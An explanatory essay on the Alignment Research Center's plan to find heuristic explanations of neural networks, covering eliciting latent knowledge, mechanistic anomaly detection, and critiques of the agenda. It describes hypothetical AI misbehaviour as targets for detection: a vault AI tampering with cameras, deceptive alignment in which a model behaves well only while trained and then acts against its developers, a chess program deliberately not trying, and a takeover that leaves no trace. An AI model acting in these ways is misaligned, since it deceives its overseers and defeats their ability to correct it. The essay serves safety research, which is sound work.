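# Paul Christiano's "Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?" and heuristic explanations of neural networks

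## The question and the plan it belonged to

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* is a short essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by its founder, Paul Christiano. ARC is a nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates the essay to December 16, 2022. A neural network is a very long calculation whose numerical settings, called weights, come from automated training, so its developers can run it and measure its outputs without knowing why it produces them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those outputs from the weights. Christiano asked whether a computer could find such explanations using roughly as much computation as it takes to train and run the network. He dropped the usual requirement that a person be able to read the explanation, but a computer would still have to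 be able to check it and use it to tell an honest success from a faked one.

That last requirement comes from a problem ARC had posed a year earlier.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a building called the SmartVault, with a diamond inside, a camera pointed at the diamond, and far more machinery than a person could operate. The AI that runs the building includes a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, a second model trained on human judgments rates the predicted footage, and the building carries out the sequence with the highest rating.

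Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, and others let a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of a diamond. The predicted footage can be identical in both cases, but the predictor could hardly have got the second case right without computing that the camera would stop showing the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such latent knowledge, including when its sensors would mislead people. Christiano and his co-authors were not satisfied with adding cameras, because sophisticated enough plans might defeat them all. A world in which people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system also seemed to them unnecessarily dangerous.

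The first approach is to add a question-answering part, a "reporter", to the predictor and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well at this. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers agree on the easy cases, so the training score cannot distinguish them. But in a hard case, where the footage would fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is fine. If the people labelling the training data make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

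*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since formalised this worry as a theorem. It describes the AI's environment as a causal diagram in which the developers cannot observe some of the variables, and proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Ordinary training might still happen to produce an honest reporter, but anyone who doesn't want to rely on chance has to look at how the model arrives at its answers, which ARC was already trying to do by 2022.

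### Asking for the reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents the change of approach. Christiano wrote it about joint work with Mark Xu, and GreaterWrong (2022) dates it November 25, 2022. The new approach replaces training a reporter with asking why the model predicts a diamond on camera.

On trusted footage, the image of the diamond might stay the same because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms into the lens, and that arrangement barely changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still stays the same, but now because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even with an atom-for-atom replica, the reason would be different. Atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance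 to leave everything looking untouched. Christiano suggested that if the robber does something after which the diamond keeps appearing for the *normal* reason, we may as well define that action as not stealing the diamond.

The reason has to come from the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives. Training rewarded the model for matching reality, which explains why it predicts diamonds, but also explains equally well why it correctly predicts tampered footage, so this explanation doesn't help distinguish the cases.

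The December essay breaks the plan into three steps:

1. Give "explanation" a formal meaning. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, which the next part of this section describes.
2. Find explanations of important model behaviours that are specific enough.
3. Take a particular instance of the behaviour and check whether it happened "because of" the explanation.

Suppose a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling human face. An explanation of this behaviour is "specific enough" to be useful for ELK only if it distinguishes a model that expects a person to be standing in front of the camera from one that expects someone to rig the camera to show a face.

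Christiano considered all three steps very difficult. He had some intuition about why the first and third should be possible, and he expected significant progress on them within six months. He had no such intuition for the second, and called it the natural candidate for the "main technical risk". Even so, he expected it to take closer to 30% of ARC's research than 70%, because it is much easier to discuss whether anyone can find explanations after settling what an explanation is. The November post divides the work the same way, although it lists the search for explanations last, and it puts each of the other two problems at about a third of ARC's research.

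### Arguments weaker than proofs

Mathematical proof is too strict a standard for explanation, though it would be the obvious way to make the term precise. Christiano did not expect that anyone could take a predictor that amounts to a detailed simulation of physics and prove from its weights that a diamond present at one moment will probably be there at the next. He thought it should still be possible to explain the pattern in some weaker sense.

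Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out what the weaker sense might be. Their starting point is a habit mathematicians already have. If you need the average of a product $XY$ and know nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ relate, you provisionally use

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y].$$

This default is the presumption of independence. For two events, it means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. A heuristic argument uses ordinary deduction and fills the gaps with this default, which anyone can overturn by pointing out a connection.

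Twin primes are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$. That gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$, a count that grows without limit, though in 2022 nobody had proved that there are infinitely many. The estimate is too low, partly because any prime $x$ above 2 is odd, so $x+2$ is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

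The same reasoning applied to the pairs $(x, x+1)$ also predicts infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The stated probability accounts only for bad luck, not for structure that nobody has noticed yet. Sometimes that structure is hard to find. A naive count predicts that $a^3+b^3=c^3$ has solutions in positive whole numbers, and lowering the estimated probability from 1 to 0 requires an intricate identity that generates larger solutions from smaller ones.

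Christiano and colleagues make the comparison between the two kinds of reasoning exact by contrasting a proof verifier with what they call a heuristic estimator. The verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns true, false or no verdict. The estimator takes a statement and a *set* of arguments and always returns a best guess, even when the set is empty. It needs a set because one argument is seldom conclusive. Alice may notice a reason to raise the estimate and Bob a reason to lower it, and the estimator has to account for both.

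A heuristic argument takes much less work than a proof, because a proof has to exclude every connection that might exist, while a heuristic argument deals only with the ones somebody has found. It is also unavoidably less reliable. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and nothing else is known about them, so the best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that $A=1$, the guess rises to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. The paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and no estimator was known to have all six.

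A small logic circuit is more like a neural network. In one of the paper's examples, a circuit takes three random bits, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1. Two gates each output 1 on 3/8 of inputs, and the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. Treating the two gates as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, but the right answer is 25% because they share an input. An estimator should be able to use the kind of argument that points out this shared input.

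Running the circuit on random inputs and counting the outcomes fails for rare events. It would take about $2^{256}$ samples to tell a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$, and for many circuits, reasoning from the circuit's structure can do it exponentially faster. The corresponding task for AI models is low probability estimation, which means estimating from a model's internals how often it will do something too rare to appear in samples.

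### Was that a glider?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked through a complete example of the plan in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which its blog lists between the November and December posts. The game of life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells which, left alone, reappears after four steps one cell to the right and one cell down.

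Some scientists watch the grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. They do not know the grid's rules or that gliders exist. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. If the two sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps, but this "A-B pattern" occurs on 0.01% of them, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model on the sensor logs, and it reproduces this higher rate. The model does so by filling a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and reading off the two sensors.

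The simplest heuristic argument for why the model produces so many A-B patterns treats every cell as independent at every step. It estimates that 10% of cells are live at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The 5% figure is exactly right, but the 0.75% figure is much too low because neighbouring cells are no longer independent by then. The argument also implies that the two sensors are independent, so it explains none of the excess A-B patterns.

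A better argument accounts for gliders, a mechanism that produces A-B patterns. At each cell, the random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing the five cells of a glider. Most of the grid is empty, so the glider's path is fairly likely to be clear. Under the rules of the game, a glider that appears on the right diagonal and isn't blocked will cross A and then, 100 steps later, B. This raises the estimate for A-B patterns to about 0.004% of timesteps, which is forty times the estimate for independent sensors but still less than half of what the scientists observe. ARC offered this as a rough estimate with errors in both directions. It leaves out gliders that form after the start, and it underestimates the debris that gets in their way.

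The argument now also provides a test for single cases. It has the form "often X and Y both happen, and then there is an A-B pattern", where X is the appearance of a glider's five cells and Y is a clear path. Given one particular A-B pattern, a program can check the model's calculation for X and Y. If both happened, a single glider caused the pattern. The test comes out negative if two separate gliders hit the two sensors with the right timing, or if the first glider crashes into debris and a new one sets off towards B from nearby.

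A glider has only five cells, so a scientist could read the argument and see what a glider is. Nobody could do that for a network with trillions of parameters, so ARC wanted a check that runs without anyone understanding the explanation. It was unclear whether such a check exists for heuristic arguments in general. ARC was "tentatively optimistic", but warned that needing one might add a major requirement to the definition in step one.

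### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The general version of the glider test is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). The Alignment Research Center formulated it in November 2022 using a function $f$, which combines an AI model with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted footage shows a safe diamond. On a trusted dataset $D$, $f(x)$ varies around its average $E[f]$, and the reasons that explain this variation are the normal ones. Given a new input $x^*$, the problem is to determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - E[f]$ the normal reasons explain and how much needs a new reason.

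Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag an ordinary input if the model handles it in a new way, and ignore a strange input if the model handles it in the usual way. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. In one of Christiano's everyday examples for language models, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the answer, or it may treat the character as not knowing it, and the sentence it writes could be the same in both cases.

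A realistic explanation will contain many separate reasons, and a few may be bad, since even careful data collection leaves a small chance of tampering. ARC proposed picking a threshold $\varepsilon$ larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons on $D$. Any part of the explanation that still accounts for a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on $D$ is "plausibly good". For a new input, the detector tries all the plausibly good parts and judges the input by the one that explains it least well.

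Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the two sensors, and another small pattern, the acorn, accounts for the remaining 0.01%. If the scientists require an explanation of at least 99.9% of the correlation, they can delete acorns from the explanation and still meet that requirement. The remaining explanation does not cover an A-B pattern caused by an acorn, so the detector flags it. A rule this cautious will also flag some harmless novelties.

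ARC had two main uses in mind. The first was catching sensor tampering. $D$ would hold situations in which the diamond really stayed in place, and the detector would reject any plan whose footage looked good for some other reason, such as a hacked camera. The second was catching deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because it has worked out that it must do so to survive, then acts against its developers once it is in use. At that point its answers would start to depend on its strategy instead of its beliefs about the world. The developers could then shut it down and retrain it on the case the detector flagged.

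All of this assumes we already have the explanation. In the Game of Life, ARC could write it down by hand because people have known about gliders for decades. For a trained network, someone has to find the explanation before the detector can work.

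## Christiano's case that explanations can be found at reasonable cost

In his essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano gives four arguments for working on the plan despite the risk that nobody can find the explanations. Only the second is directly about how hard the search would be. In the others, he compares ARC's goal with what interpretability researchers already want, asks what else would fail if the search were hopeless, and considers what ARC could still salvage.

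### A lower bar than readability

Suppose a network contains a single neuron that is active exactly when the model represents a person as being in front of the camera. We could support this reading with two experiments, which should show that switching the neuron on makes faces appear in the predicted footage and that the neuron tends to fire in situations where we would expect a person to be there. Christiano thought that finding this neuron is the hard part of explaining why the model predicts faces. After that, distinguishing a real person from a rigged camera is comparatively easy, because the neuron is inactive when there is only a picture.

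He called this a caricature and didn't expect real networks to contain a "human neuron". The belief might be a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons' activity, or some more complicated function of that activity. But interpretability researchers have to find that direction or function too, so the two projects share their main difficulty. Interpretability researchers usually also want an explanation that is short or that a person can follow, which Christiano considered much more demanding than finding any explanation at all.

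Christiano cautioned that an account that convinces a researcher might still fail to be a valid heuristic argument, and that he could not say how often this would happen without a better definition of heuristic argument. ARC's later standard shows that the gap can be large. In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, the researcher Michael Winer lists inferences that ARC's methods must never make, such as concluding that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples. Under that rule, the two experiments on the human neuron could suggest where to look, but they could not be part of the explanation, which has to derive the behaviour from the weights. ARC's goal is therefore easier than ordinary interpretability in one respect and stricter in another, and Christiano's comparison doesn't show which difference matters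 more.

### Searching for the explanation alongside the model

If ARC had a formal definition of explanation and a program to check candidates, finding an explanation would be a search problem with a computable score. Training is also a search, through possible weights, and Christiano compared how much computation the two searches take.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. One simple behaviour to explain is that the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output. An explanation with 175 billion parameters would be far too long to read. But if no explanation needs to be longer than that, searching for one should be no harder than searching for GPT-3's parameters was.

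This is easy to see for an exhaustive search. There are $2^b$ strings of $b$ bits, so trying every candidate explanation takes no longer than trying every candidate model, provided the explanation has no more bits than the model. Local search, which is closer to real training, makes small random changes to a model and keeps those that improve its score. Here the claim about size must hold at every step. If we have a good explanation of the model at step $N$, the change that turns it into a good explanation at step $N+1$ must be no larger than the change to the model. Real training uses gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. This is more complicated to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument good enough for local search could plausibly be extended to it.

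He then gave a counterexample to his own premise. The rules of the game of life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a particular correlation between cells might exist only because of a pattern of 250 cells. Describing that pattern takes 250 bits, at one bit per cell. A blind search through 250-bit strings has

$$2^{250}/2^{200} = 2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$$

times as many candidates as a search through 200-bit strings. There is no limit to how bad this can get, because patterns can be as large as you like while the rules stay the same.

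The repair relies on how common such a pattern must be to matter. In ARC's glider example, gliders explain the link between the two sensors only because the simulated grid is big enough for gliders to appear in it by chance. ARC estimates that one appears in about every 25,000 cells. A program could therefore generate random patches of cells and watch what happens in them. If it used as much computation on this as the model uses on its own random grid, gliders would appear about as often as they do in the model's grid. A pattern too rare for this program to find would also be too rare in the model's grid to cause a common correlation.

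Christiano's conjecture, amended accordingly, is that the compute needed to find an explanation is bounded by the compute needed to find *and run* the model. A search that runs in parallel with training should find the structure that training puts into the weights, and a search that uses about as much compute as running the model should find any structure that appears only when the model runs.

The glider example is an easy case because gliders arise by chance in a random grid, which is easy to imitate. Even after finding a glider, recognising that gliders explain something requires the checking program, which ARC did not yet have. Christiano said that his discussion skipped many complexities. He claimed only that the conjecture looked plausible to him and that nobody had found a clear counterexample.

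*Competing with sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2025, states the conjecture more carefully. In its "train and explain" version, every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explanation should let a program predict the network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. ARC's main version of the principle limits the explanation's length to a constant multiple of the number of parameters, but leaves out how anyone would find it. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total compute would double, which ARC considered a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

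Both versions remain conjectures, and neither is fully formal, because ARC has no definition of a "mechanistic" prediction. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured a stronger version, that such predictions can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The weaker claim that they can at least match sampling has not been refuted.

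The possibility of obfuscated weights is another reason to search for explanations during training rather than afterwards. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. Winer writes that if someone did this to a network's weights, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC wants to avoid this problem by recording structure as training adds it. The claim that explanations can be found efficiently therefore applies only to networks whose training someone has observed, and gives no assurance about weights from an unknown source.

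### Primes and impostors

Christiano's third argument is that if explanations are too hard to find, alignment may have a worse problem than ARC's plan failing. Suppose a system like the SmartVault is protecting people instead of a diamond. If protecting them keeps getting harder, for instance because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, then eventually most actions that *appear* to keep people safe will work by tampering with the sensors. A powerful search for good-looking outcomes is only safe if something can distinguish these actions from ones that actually protect people.

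This led him to consider two conjectures. The first, tractability of explanation, is that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish the good actions from the bad ones. The second, tractability of discrimination, is that we can efficiently find a test that separates them, with or without an explanation. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't rely on anything special about tampering, so he was inclined to extend both conjectures to any two clearly different mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

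If discrimination fails, even someone with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations could not train a reporter to indicate whether the people are safe, because training could not find the necessary test. Christiano thought "eliciting" would then be the wrong word, because in a deep sense the model wouldn't know that it was tampering.

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for a case where this might happen, and its best candidate comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. You pick a random whole number $a$ below $n$ and divide $a^n$ by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, $n$ passes. All primes pass, and almost everything that passes is prime. The important exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every $a$.

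The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. Fermat proved that if $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. For the three factors of 561, the exponents $p-1$ are 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by each factor that doesn't divide $a$, and multiplying by $a$ shows that $a^{561}$ and $a$ have the same remainder. If a factor does divide $a$, both remainders are 0. Since $a^{561}$ and $a$ have the same remainder for all three factors, they also have the same remainder on division by 561, so 561 passes. This happens because three separate divisions work out by coincidence, whereas a prime passes because it has no smaller factors.

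The Miller–Rabin test catches it by looking at how the calculation reaches 1. If $n$ is prime, the only numbers whose square leaves remainder 1 are $1$ and $-1$. For $a=2$ and $n=561$, repeated squaring gives

$$2^{35}\equiv 263,\quad 2^{70}\equiv 166,\quad 2^{140}\equiv 67,\quad 2^{280}\equiv 1 \pmod{561}.$$

So 67 squared leaves remainder 1, since $67^2 = 4489 = 8\times 561 + 1$. But 67 is neither $1$ nor $-1$ modulo 561, so 561 cannot be prime. The calculation also gives us factors of 561. Since $67^2-1 = 66\times 68$ is a multiple of 561, the factors of 561 must be divided between 66 and 68, and 33 divides 66 while 17 divides 68.

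Suppose someone who has only the Fermat test asks an AI to find a large "prime" with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Carmichael numbers are very rare among random numbers, but that doesn't prevent this, because the search doesn't pick numbers at random. Christiano's worry about sensors is similar, because tampering may be rare in ordinary life and still be what a strong optimiser finds.

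An efficient test can separate the two cases, so the example is not a counterexample. It comes close because the Fermat test offers no obvious route to the better test, Miller–Rabin, which is more complicated. Mathematicians did not have a test like it until the 1970s. Gradient descent might likewise learn something like the Fermat test and never reach the improvement. Christiano hoped for a short recipe that would turn the weak test into a strong one, such as "randomise these parts of the calculation", with fewer parameters than the weak test. He did not have one, but wrote that finding one for primes would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

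Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He did not know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart, but he considered this weak evidence for the claim. A statement about every possible circuit would have consequences all over mathematics, and it is hard to look for counterexamples without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms". The 20% is for a general theorem, so it is not an estimate of how often real tampering could be detected. If the theorem is false, ARC would look for something special about tampering.

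Many other approaches would struggle too. Interpretability could not reveal a difference that no efficient procedure can compute. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would not help if the best plans depended on a predictor with the same defect. One possible solution would be to make tampering harder than doing the job properly, but Christiano was still wary of relying on better sensors, because only the balance of physical power would then stop the most capable AI systems.

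This argument makes the question more important, but it doesn't make explanations more likely to be found. It also covers only one way for ARC to fail. If people can find good tests but not good explanations, ARC's plan fails while other approaches remain viable. Christiano responded with an intuition that if we understood why discrimination is tractable, a similar argument would more likely than not show that explanation is tractable too.

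### What partial success would be worth

ARC was aiming for what Christiano called a decisive solution. This meant stating robust assumptions about machine learning, proving that a method has certain properties under them, and arguing convincingly that those properties remove the reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower people. But he attributed less than half of ARC's expected impact to such solutions. If the other two steps worked, which he called "a big if", but the search for explanations failed in the worst case, there would still be algorithms that find explanations in practice. Interpretability researchers would also have a precise goal, a way to measure progress towards it, and examples of failed searches that show where the real difficulty lies.

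A sceptic could reply that ARC is playing a "shell game", moving all the difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations" and then taking credit for the rest. Christiano's main answer was that alignment has traditionally been hard partly because nobody can define what they want. Turning alignment into a well-posed search problem would remove some of that difficulty, even if the search proved intractable.

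That answer works only if ARC produces the well-posed problem, and so far it has done so only in part. The matching sampling principle lets ARC measure whether a prediction from the weights comes as close to the truth as sampling does. There has been less progress on the step Christiano found more intuitive in 2022, checking whether a particular output happened for the normal reason. According to Winer, nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

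### The two bets of 2026

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, announced that he was coming back as executive director and restated the plan as two bets.

The first bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Suppose you simulate billiard balls on a table and find, to your surprise, that they spend more time at one end. In essentially every case like this, Christiano writes, people have eventually understood the dynamics well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this kind of belief the no-coincidence principle. Christiano believes that neural networks differ from other computations only in being far more complex, and he considers the bet "very likely to be true". Networks still look like an exception, because nobody can calculate from how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 works how often it solves random mathematics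 problems, although that rate is easy to measure. Researchers have also proposed formal versions of the principle, which are easier to test.

The second bet, a broader form of the 2022 conjecture, is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, so perhaps it can also find explanations for them, once somebody knows how to set up the search. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

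One reader said Christiano's conjecture sounded like a bet on P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the bet might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. His conjecture covers only explanations of things that a feasible search has already found, not arbitrary search problems. It also gives ARC a reason to abandon methods early. Christiano is prepared to give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training does.

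Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, extending them to models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for one small organisation. If the work is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

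ARC may not have much longer than that. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, that Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

ARC's intended use for explanations has also changed. In 2022, they were mainly a standard for judging individual outputs. In *Returning to ARC*, the aim is to use them to predict how a model will generalise to situations unlike its training, and then to train the model on that prediction. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. An ordinary loss depends only on behaviour during training, so it cannot distinguish a model that always tells the truth from one that does so only when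 it believes it is being trained. An explanation of why the second model's answers are accurate would have to include that belief. Developers could then predict that its accuracy will drop once it is in use, and penalise the model for this in advance.

Christiano illustrated this in the comments with a chess program that sometimes does not try to play well. ARC's method would never output the sentence "the model is not trying". But if you used it to estimate the program's chance of winning a particular game, the estimate would be lower in games where the program isn't trying, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to winning. Similarly, you could estimate how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if someone investigated it, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

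The number would not jump if the takeover left nothing for the investigators to notice. One response is to ask what a large investigation would find if it began at the most damning moment, with all the AI systems switched off. Christiano thinks that answering questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". At some point ARC would have to return to the older problem of identifying the diamond that causes the picture. It hasn't spent much time on that recently because Christiano expects that finding any explanation will be the bottleneck.

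## Why critics doubt it, and how ARC replies

The most detailed case against the plan comes from David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, who left because he had become very sceptical that the plan could succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts its chances at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Giving such a low number made him nervous, but he reasoned that the stakes are so high that raising it just to avoid looking overconfident would persuade him to work there again. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another paves a road in New York. He warned that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan, so ARC may have answers that he missed. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

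Several people defended the plan in the comments. In 2026 someone "back at ARC", evidently Christiano, added a much longer reply, abandoning some of the ideas Matolcsi had attacked.

### Does every pattern have a reason?

As Matolcsi describes it, ARC's no-coincidence principle says that every surprising mathematical statement should have an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement itself. ARC tested the principle on famous theorems and conjectures, and found that the twin prime conjecture fits it well but the Hadamard conjecture does not.

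A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. We can try the presumption of independence on it. There are $2^{n^2}$ grids of size $n$, and two random rows agree in exactly half their positions with probability about $\sqrt{2/\pi n}$. Treating all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of rows as independent gives an expected number of

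$$2^{n^2}\left(\frac{2}{\pi n}\right)^{n(n-1)/4}.$$

For $n=100$ this is roughly $2^{-8000}$, so the naive estimate is that no such grid exists. But mathematicians know how to construct one, so the estimate must be missing some structure. A construction supplies that structure for the sizes it covers, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason that covers every multiple of 4. Mathematicians still overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true. Matolcsi concluded that ARC is now "sort of committed" to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation everyone has missed. He found this an awkward foundation for an alignment plan.

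One conjecture that still lacks an explanation does not refute the principle, because mathematicians often find explanations late. But ARC could say the same about any other example. Without a formal language for explanations, or an agreed measure of their length, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without writing down such a language, and Matolcsi thought that doing so would be a revolutionary achievement. By the time he left, ARC had given that project lower priority to work on parts of the plan closer to neural networks.

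Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher who came to the field from mathematics, raised a related doubt in a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview by ARC's Jacob Hilton. Vaintrob thought heuristic arguments were worth studying, but saw little evidence that a theory of independence assumptions should be the foundation for everything else. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, which are simple rules applied to a grid, as in the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting and even useful to physicists without being the basis of physics. Vaintrob wanted to see ARC's idea tried on real cases. For example, an image network can recognise the random texture of a cat's fur, but ARC had not suggested which parts of that calculation to treat as independent.

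Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and did not think his answer fully rebutted it. He was comfortable defending a loose version of the idea, in which researchers try to explain networks and then use the explanations for tasks such as anomaly detection, but he thought ARC had spent too much effort on its most specific version. He still preferred a mathematical approach to interpretability researchers' more informal explanations, partly because those had seldom beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that this test was too strict for a young science, because it would have given Darwin no credit until someone used his theory to breed better crops.

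They also differed over how much to assume about networks. Vaintrob pointed out that some assumptions in physics hold up under small disturbances, and that physicists have built their most successful theories on these. He expected researchers who started from real networks to find such assumptions and develop better mathematics as a result, whereas a theorist who fears that training will break any assumption is tempted to make none.

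### Facts learned from the world

Matolcsi's biggest worry was about data. If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and everything that led to it, none of which is inside the network. An explanation of the network has to take this pattern as given, as an empirical regularity.

An explanation that can take empirical regularities as given might take too much as given. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to. Someone could call that an empirical regularity too, and the explanation would then give no warning if the model was only pretending. ARC needed a way to accept "Obama" as a regularity while breaking the good behaviour down into its causes, which might include a desire for power and a belief that pretending is the best way to get it. Matolcsi came to think that this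 was the central question of the plan, and that ARC kept postponing it because nobody had made any progress on it.

An ARC researcher, speaking personally, replied that the best case for the research was an intermediate goal. A formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's intended uses did not work out. Matolcsi asked for one use that did not require solving empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception they had found was estimating how often a model causes a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, and they did not find it especially compelling. They still thought it easier to develop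 explanations first, because that would make the problem of real data more concrete, but agreed that both were worth working on.

When Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers were willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In his 2026 reply, Christiano agrees that this was frightening, because a model's honesty might then be a brute fact too. ARC now holds that every regularity in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that only facts about data from an unknown source can remain unexplained. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the two programs and the rules, more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

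Christiano would prefer an explanation to assume the simplest set of facts about the data from which the model's performance follows. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, which a tiny part of the network can store. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the whole model, because you cannot state it without specifying the model. No sensible learning system would adopt the hypothesis that the training data contains only cases where this particular model behaves well, even though the world could be arranged that way. The explanation should therefore derive the good behaviour from many small facts about the data, together with the model's machinery for planning, memory and inference.

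This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it replaces a judgment about which facts are basic with a preference for simplicity. It depends on finding a set of facts much smaller than the model that still accounts for its behaviour. Christiano admits this won't always be possible. If the training data is the output of a random function, for instance, no description is shorter than the list of outputs. He expects models that do interesting internal work to have such a set, and thinks they are the only ones that could be misaligned. ARC could test this quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it cannot yet do.

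Using real data raises another difficulty. ARC forbids its methods from assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its behaviour in a sample, but nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Winer, in his account for the Alignment Research Center, replies that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way. So ARC can learn about the world from samples as long as it analyses the model itself mechanistically.

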